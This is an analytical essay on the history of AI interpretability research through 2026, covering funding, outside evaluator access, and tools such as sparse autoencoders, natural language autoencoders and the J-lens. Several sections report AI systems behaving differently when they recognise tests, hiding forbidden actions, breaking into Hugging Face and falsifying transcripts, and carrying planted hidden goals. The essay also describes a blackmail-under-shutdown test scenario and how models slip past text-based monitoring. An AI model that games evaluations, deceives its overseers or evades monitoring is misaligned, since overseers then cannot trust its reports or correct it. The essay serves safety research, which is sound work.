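Philanthropy supported much of the early growth. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had given "millions" of dollars in grants for this research by 2024. They name Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute as sources. These funders mainly wanted to reduce the risk from advanced AI. Saphra and Wiegreffe warn that some of the money could disappear if people working on that risk lose faith in interpretability.

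The clearest effect of this money was to encourage NLP researchers to adopt the newer label. There is less evidence that it changed what they studied. Many remained interested in linguistics and automata theory (the mathematics of simple abstract machines), which were not priorities for the safety funders.

Laboratories seem to have had more influence over which topics researchers studied. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that other researchers often focus on Anthropic's work, and cite 11 follow-ups in 2024 to its 2023 results on sparse autoencoders. One was Anthropic's own study of Claude 3 Sonnet, and others came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and independent researchers.

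The method would probably have spread whoever announced it, because Conjecture had published first and small SAEs took little compute to train. That pattern therefore doesn't prove that researchers were following Anthropic. Anthropic's prominence may have had more effect on how many people dropped other projects to work on SAEs. Google DeepMind's negative results in 2025 then discouraged that work.

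Venture-backed Goodfire counts biologists and materials scientists among its customers, so its researchers have reasons to study models of DNA and molecules that a safety charity would not have given them. The field's funders overlap more than one would expect from the number of institutions. Anthropic conducts interpretability research and invested in Goodfire. Eric Schmidt invested in Goodfire's 2026 round, and the philanthropy named after him commissioned the 2025 agenda. Comparing the projects these funders accepted with those they turned down would be a better test of their influence.

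### Insiders and outsiders

Access to models divides researchers more clearly than money does. Anyone can repeat an experiment on GPT-2 or Gemma 2, but only Anthropic can make an attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers found the same "Texas" step in Gemma 2 2B, but this did not show whether Anthropic had described Haiku correctly.

Open weights narrow this gap. In February 2026 Goodfire described recording activations from a trillion-parameter model, so outsiders with enough computing power are no longer limited to small models. But weights alone don't show how a company trained a model, which tests it ran during training, or what the model did when employees used it.

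Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that this missing information is essential. Outside evaluators had usually received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did it much earlier in development, so tests of a final version could not have caught them. Apollo asked for access equivalent to an employee's. Altman had promised something similar on 12 September, after Anthropic made such a pledge.

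The November agreements gave outsiders less than that. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with access limited to what the project requires. The team would receive selected unreleased models, copies saved during training, and some training data. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

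Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticized the terms in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that talking to employees matters because it reveals what an assessor has failed to ask about. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for this kind of assessment, that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them over time.

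Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

These terms would let readers see where the evidence is incomplete, which they usually cannot do when a company reports on its own models. Other researchers still could not repeat the work, because in Goodfire's part of the program an explanation of an OpenAI model could become public without the activations needed to check it.

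## Changing safety goals, 2018 to 2026

OpenAI brought Goodfire in to look for faults in particular models, which had been one of Chris Olah's first hopes for interpretability. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who later joined Anthropic, wrote up Olah's views in 2019. Olah hoped that researchers could catch dangerous behaviour by reading a network's internals before a company deployed it. He also hoped for a science of neural networks that would let developers build them more deliberately, instead of training one and finding out afterward what it could do.

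Anthropic's group gave similar reasons when it turned to language models in 2021. In a passage that testingthewaters quotes, Elhage and colleagues wrote that reverse engineering might help explain current safety problems, identify new ones and perhaps anticipate those of future models.

In 2022 Neel Nanda collected 20 "theories of impact", or ways interpretability might reduce the risk from advanced AI. They ranged from auditing a model for deception to forecasting what future systems would do. These uses need different kinds of understanding, because an auditor may only have to find one fault in one model, while a forecaster needs regularities that hold across many models.

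### Ruling out a failure

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described the most ambitious goal, a "north star" of enabling researchers to support claims such as "a model will never lie". Ordinary testing can't support such claims because it measures average behaviour on a sample. A model that lies on one prompt in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of completing a test of 10,000 random prompts without lying. To rule out lying, researchers need a claim that covers every possible input.

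Olah thought a complete list of a model's features might make such a claim possible. A model has far too many possible inputs to check one by one, but researchers might be able to check its features instead. They would first have to solve superposition and then make the method work on large models. Olah limited the goal to "deliberate" failures, admitted that it was very unclear how to define those, and thought there was a significant chance the plan wouldn't work.

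In the essay, Olah also defended the slow, bottom-up style of the circuits work. Researchers who start with a plausible idea can easily find false support for it. For example, image classifiers contain dog-head detectors, and the layer just before them contains detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe on that earlier layer can predict dog heads very accurately, even though the layer may have no dog-head feature. Olah wanted an account of features and weights that people could use to check broader claims.

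Olah expected researchers to learn more by following their own curiosity than by working backward from safety goals. By the end of 2026, the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had moved away from this view.

### Amodei's 2027 target

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei compared the goal of interpretability to an MRI scan. Developers would scan a model for vulnerability to jailbreaks and tendencies to lie or seek power. They would then adjust its training and scan it again, as a doctor checks whether a treatment is working.

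Amodei argued that behavioural tests could not reliably detect deception because a deceptive model might behave well during them. Examining a model's internals could also provide evidence in the dispute over how seriously to take the risk that models would plan to deceive people. Nobody had caught a model doing this in real use, so both sides relied mostly on theoretical arguments.

The essay stated Anthropic's goal that interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also bet strongly that a sophisticated and reliable scan that worked even on very advanced AI would exist within 5 to 10 years. The 2027 date matched his expectation that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

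Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. He opposed requiring companies to perform such scans because nobody yet knew what a law should specify, and suggested that governments make companies disclose their safety practices instead.

### Two critics and the replies

In 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an AI safety researcher, reviewed Nanda's list and rejected most of it. Segerie argued that using interpretability to audit models for deception was infeasible, that interpretability was a poor guide to future systems, and that more of the available people should do other safety work. Segerie later became more optimistic about the technical side, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and methods for reading and steering models through directions in their activations. Segerie did not withdraw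 the argument about priorities.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, raised a more basic objection in 2025. A large model's behaviour comes from an enormous number of small interacting parts, and Hendrycks doubted that anyone could compress this into an explanation short enough for a person to understand without losing most of what matters. The alternative was to start with a high-level property such as honesty and look for patterns across the whole network that track it. Hendrycks had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems and thought the field's disappointments were foreseeable.

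Olah partly answered the compression argument in a 2023 essay. Features often come in families, like the ten curve detectors, so one explanation covers many of them. Olah pointed to neurons in language models that each detect a particular word in a particular language, and hoped that such families would organize millions of features much as a database organizes its entries. But most of the evidence came from image models, and Olah conceded that superposition had made similar structure much harder to find in language models.

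The dog-head example is a problem for Hendrycks's alternative because a direction that seems to track honesty on a set of examples may instead track something that usually accompanies honesty.

Google DeepMind's team conceded more to the critics in December 2025, when it gave up on near-complete reverse engineering. It also cited several useful results that researchers had achieved with a very incomplete understanding of their models. Hendrycks could therefore be right about full explanations even if partial ones are useful.

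### Hidden goals and test awareness

Anthropic tried out such partial understanding in an "auditing game". A red team trained a flaw into a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and several blue teams had to find out what it was. Amodei reported that multiple blue teams succeeded and that some used interpretability productively. The game is a useful test because the organizers know the flaw and can score the auditors.

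The blue teams may not have needed interpretability, since searching the training data by meaning also worked well. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments with the game, the successful interpretability tools worked by helping auditors trace odd behaviour to the data that caused it. Such tracing would help less if the harmful data were extremely rare or no specific data were responsible.

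Later in 2025 Anthropic faced a real problem of this kind while auditing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. On the company's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. However, Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognizing tests, and when it recognized one, it chose the most ethical action, so the result was little evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

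Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded by subtracting a steering vector for test awareness from Sonnet 4.5's activations. With this awareness partly suppressed, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time.

Fine-tuning or better data would often solve a problem like this one. Google DeepMind's team thought steering had an advantage here because, at least in the long term, it is very difficult to write scenarios realistic enough to fool a capable model. Steering lets researchers reuse existing scenarios.

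The increase is good evidence that the 0% was misleading, but 8% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. The true rate could be higher, because the vector only partly suppressed the model's awareness, or lower, because changing a model's activations can disturb its behaviour in other ways. Subtracting random directions of the same size would show how much of the increase came from this disturbance.

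### From activations to text and back

To suppress test awareness, researchers first had to think of looking for it. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in ordinary sentences without being told what to look for. An NLA works like a sparse autoencoder, except that a piece of text takes the place of the list of features. It uses three copies of the same language model:

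1. The first copy, the target, reads some text, and the researchers record one of its activations, h. Training does not change this copy.
2. The second copy, the activation verbalizer, takes h as input and writes a description.
3. The third copy, the activation reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an activation, ĥ.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the second and third copies to make ĥ more similar to h.

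Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the method rewards descriptions that preserve enough information to reconstruct the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested. For example, the descriptions included a user's occupation when the model could have inferred it from the conversation. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the descriptions included "rabbit" before the model reached the rhyme. Anthropic's attribution graphs had shown the same kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

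Anthropic used NLAs in its audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In one simulated scenario, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds information it could use to blackmail the engineer. In some runs Claude did not blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about suspecting a test, but the NLA's descriptions included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

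In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, 16% of the NLA's descriptions showed signs that Claude was aware of being tested, although Claude never mentioned this. The figure was 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and below 1% for real conversations with users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data.

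The low figure for real conversations shows that the verbalizer does not report suspicion in every text. But benchmark problems and staged scenarios also read differently from ordinary conversations, so the verbalizer may partly be describing text that looks artificial, whether or not the model represents the situation as a test.

In the clearest practical success, NLAs helped Anthropic find the training data that made an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answer English questions in other languages, an outcome researchers could check.

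Anthropic also returned to the auditing game with an automated auditor and a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's hidden motivation produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips, and the auditor had to identify that motivation. Without access to the training data, an auditor with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for an auditor without one, even with other interpretability tools.

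That is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts. If attempts were independent, ten attempts with a 12% chance each would find the motivation at least once about 72% of the time, but in a real audit nobody would know which of the ten answers was right.

### Invented explanations

The most serious weakness of NLAs is that their descriptions can be false. In one example, the description quoted a phrase, "Wearing my white jacket", that was not in the text. False statements about the model's reasoning would be much harder to catch than this mistake, which a reader can find by checking the text.

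Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training rewards only the reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. An invented detail does not lower the score if it leads the reconstructor to the right activation, perhaps by evoking the right kind of scene. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them with other methods before fully trusting them.

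NLAs also take a lot of compute to run, because they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation. At 300 tokens per activation, describing one layer's activations for a 10,000-token transcript would take three million tokens. That is too much for large-scale monitoring during training, where OpenAI uses probes that need far less compute.

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) proposed a method whose output is easier to check. A language model receives a direction and writes a passage that should activate it strongly, rather than a description of it. Anyone can then run the original model on the passage and measure how strongly it activates the direction. For Qwen3.6-27B, these passages reproduced unfamiliar activations more closely than an NLA or a search through existing text did. The method also found text that activated 89%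 of the SAE features it had not seen in training. It was about as good as NLAs at identifying the concept behind a steering vector.

This check confirms that a passage activates a direction, but a person still has to work out which property of the passage activates it. People had earlier misread neurons for the same reason, when they interpreted them from the examples that activated them most strongly.

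### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026 Anthropic introduced a cheaper tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It corrects the main weakness of the logit lens, the assumption that every layer stores information in the same directions. The J-lens first estimates how the remaining layers would translate the activation:

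1. For an activation at layer ℓ, calculate how a small change in it would alter the final-layer vectors for the same token and all later ones. This table of effects is called a Jacobian.
2. Average the tables over many token positions and 1,000 varied prompts to get a single table, J_ℓ, for each layer.
3. To read an activation h, multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's usual final step:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

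4. Sort the vocabulary by score and read the words at the top.

Suppose a middle layer represents "bug" as the direction (1, 0), but the final step reads "bug" from the direction (0, 1). The logit lens takes the dot product of the two, which is 0, so it doesn't detect the word. If J_ℓ maps (1, 0) to (0, 1), the J-lens gives a dot product of 1 and detects it.

The averaging in step 2 separates words the model is generally disposed to output from the effects of a particular prompt. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five, but the J-lens showed "halfway" and "done" and words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", none of which appeared in the answer. On other prompts, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code or a possible prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack it) in search results.

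Anthropic's researchers believe that these words mark a small "workspace" that the model uses for deliberate reasoning, alongside much more automatic processing. They borrowed the term from a theory of human consciousness but took no position on whether models have experiences. When they suppressed the workspace, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex internal reasoning. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an example with a Spanish passage. After an intervention on the representation of "Spanish", Claude answered a question that depended on the language by naming Victor Hugo, a French writer, but still continued the passage in good Spanish.

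In safety audits, the J-lens sometimes showed the words "fake" or "fictional" while a model was being tested. Removing the corresponding representations could bring out hidden malicious behaviour, which agrees with the earlier steering result for Sonnet 4.5. The J-lens also showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code.

The researchers then used the idea to change a model's behaviour by training it to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, which they had not directly trained. Removing the new ethical concepts from the workspace largely undid the improvement, which is stronger evidence for the theory than the word lists alone.

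The J-lens returns only a ranked list of words, so its output can't contain a made-up story, as an NLA's can, but it also gives little idea of how the words are related. In its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers. Some token positions also add noise to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey reduced this noise by grouping similar activations, calculating a separate table for each group and largely discarding the groups that gave poor results.

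*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, an outside test of the new method, reports that the older logit lens did better in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. More data and other adjustments did not change the outcome. This shows that the J-lens is not better on every model. But the logit lens first worked well on GPT-2 and was unreliable on some other model families, so the result is weaker evidence about a model such as Sonnet 4.5.

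### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had changed direction over the previous year. Before that, it had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and explaining how the parts interact. It now gave more attention to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing basic research on how models think and generalize, at several levels of detail.

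Lindsey's reasons mostly concerned changes in AI models. Companies had relied on "black-box" monitoring, which means reading what a model writes. This works less well when a model does more of its reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems that way. OpenAI had reported a similar decline in how well people could monitor GPT-6 Astra. Lindsey therefore thought "white-box" monitoring, which inspects activations, had become more urgent.

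AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" and what had influenced its decision. Lindsey's team had worked on several such investigations at Anthropic. Written records may not be enough to answer these questions, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had falsified parts of some of their transcripts. Lindsey also wanted to predict how training would affect a model's alignment.

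Amodei's target for 2027 was less than a month away. Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese summary of the update, reports that Anthropic did not yet consider white-box monitoring reliable enough to be a main safeguard, though it could catch some problems that black-box monitoring missed.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, but largely because it was disappointed with its own research. In a talk titled *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalled learning little in early 2024, when the team was trying to improve SAE scores.

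Anthropic's team has kept building complicated tools. An NLA requires reinforcement learning on two copies of a language model. Under DeepMind's rule of starting with the simplest methods, researchers would try this only after those had failed. The NLA helped in the auditing game where other interpretability tools did not, which gives some support for the extra effort. The NLA and the J-lens both turn an activation directly into words, rather than breaking the model down into parts as Olah had wanted to do in 2023. Researchers then have to confirm what those words mean by changing the model or checking its training data.
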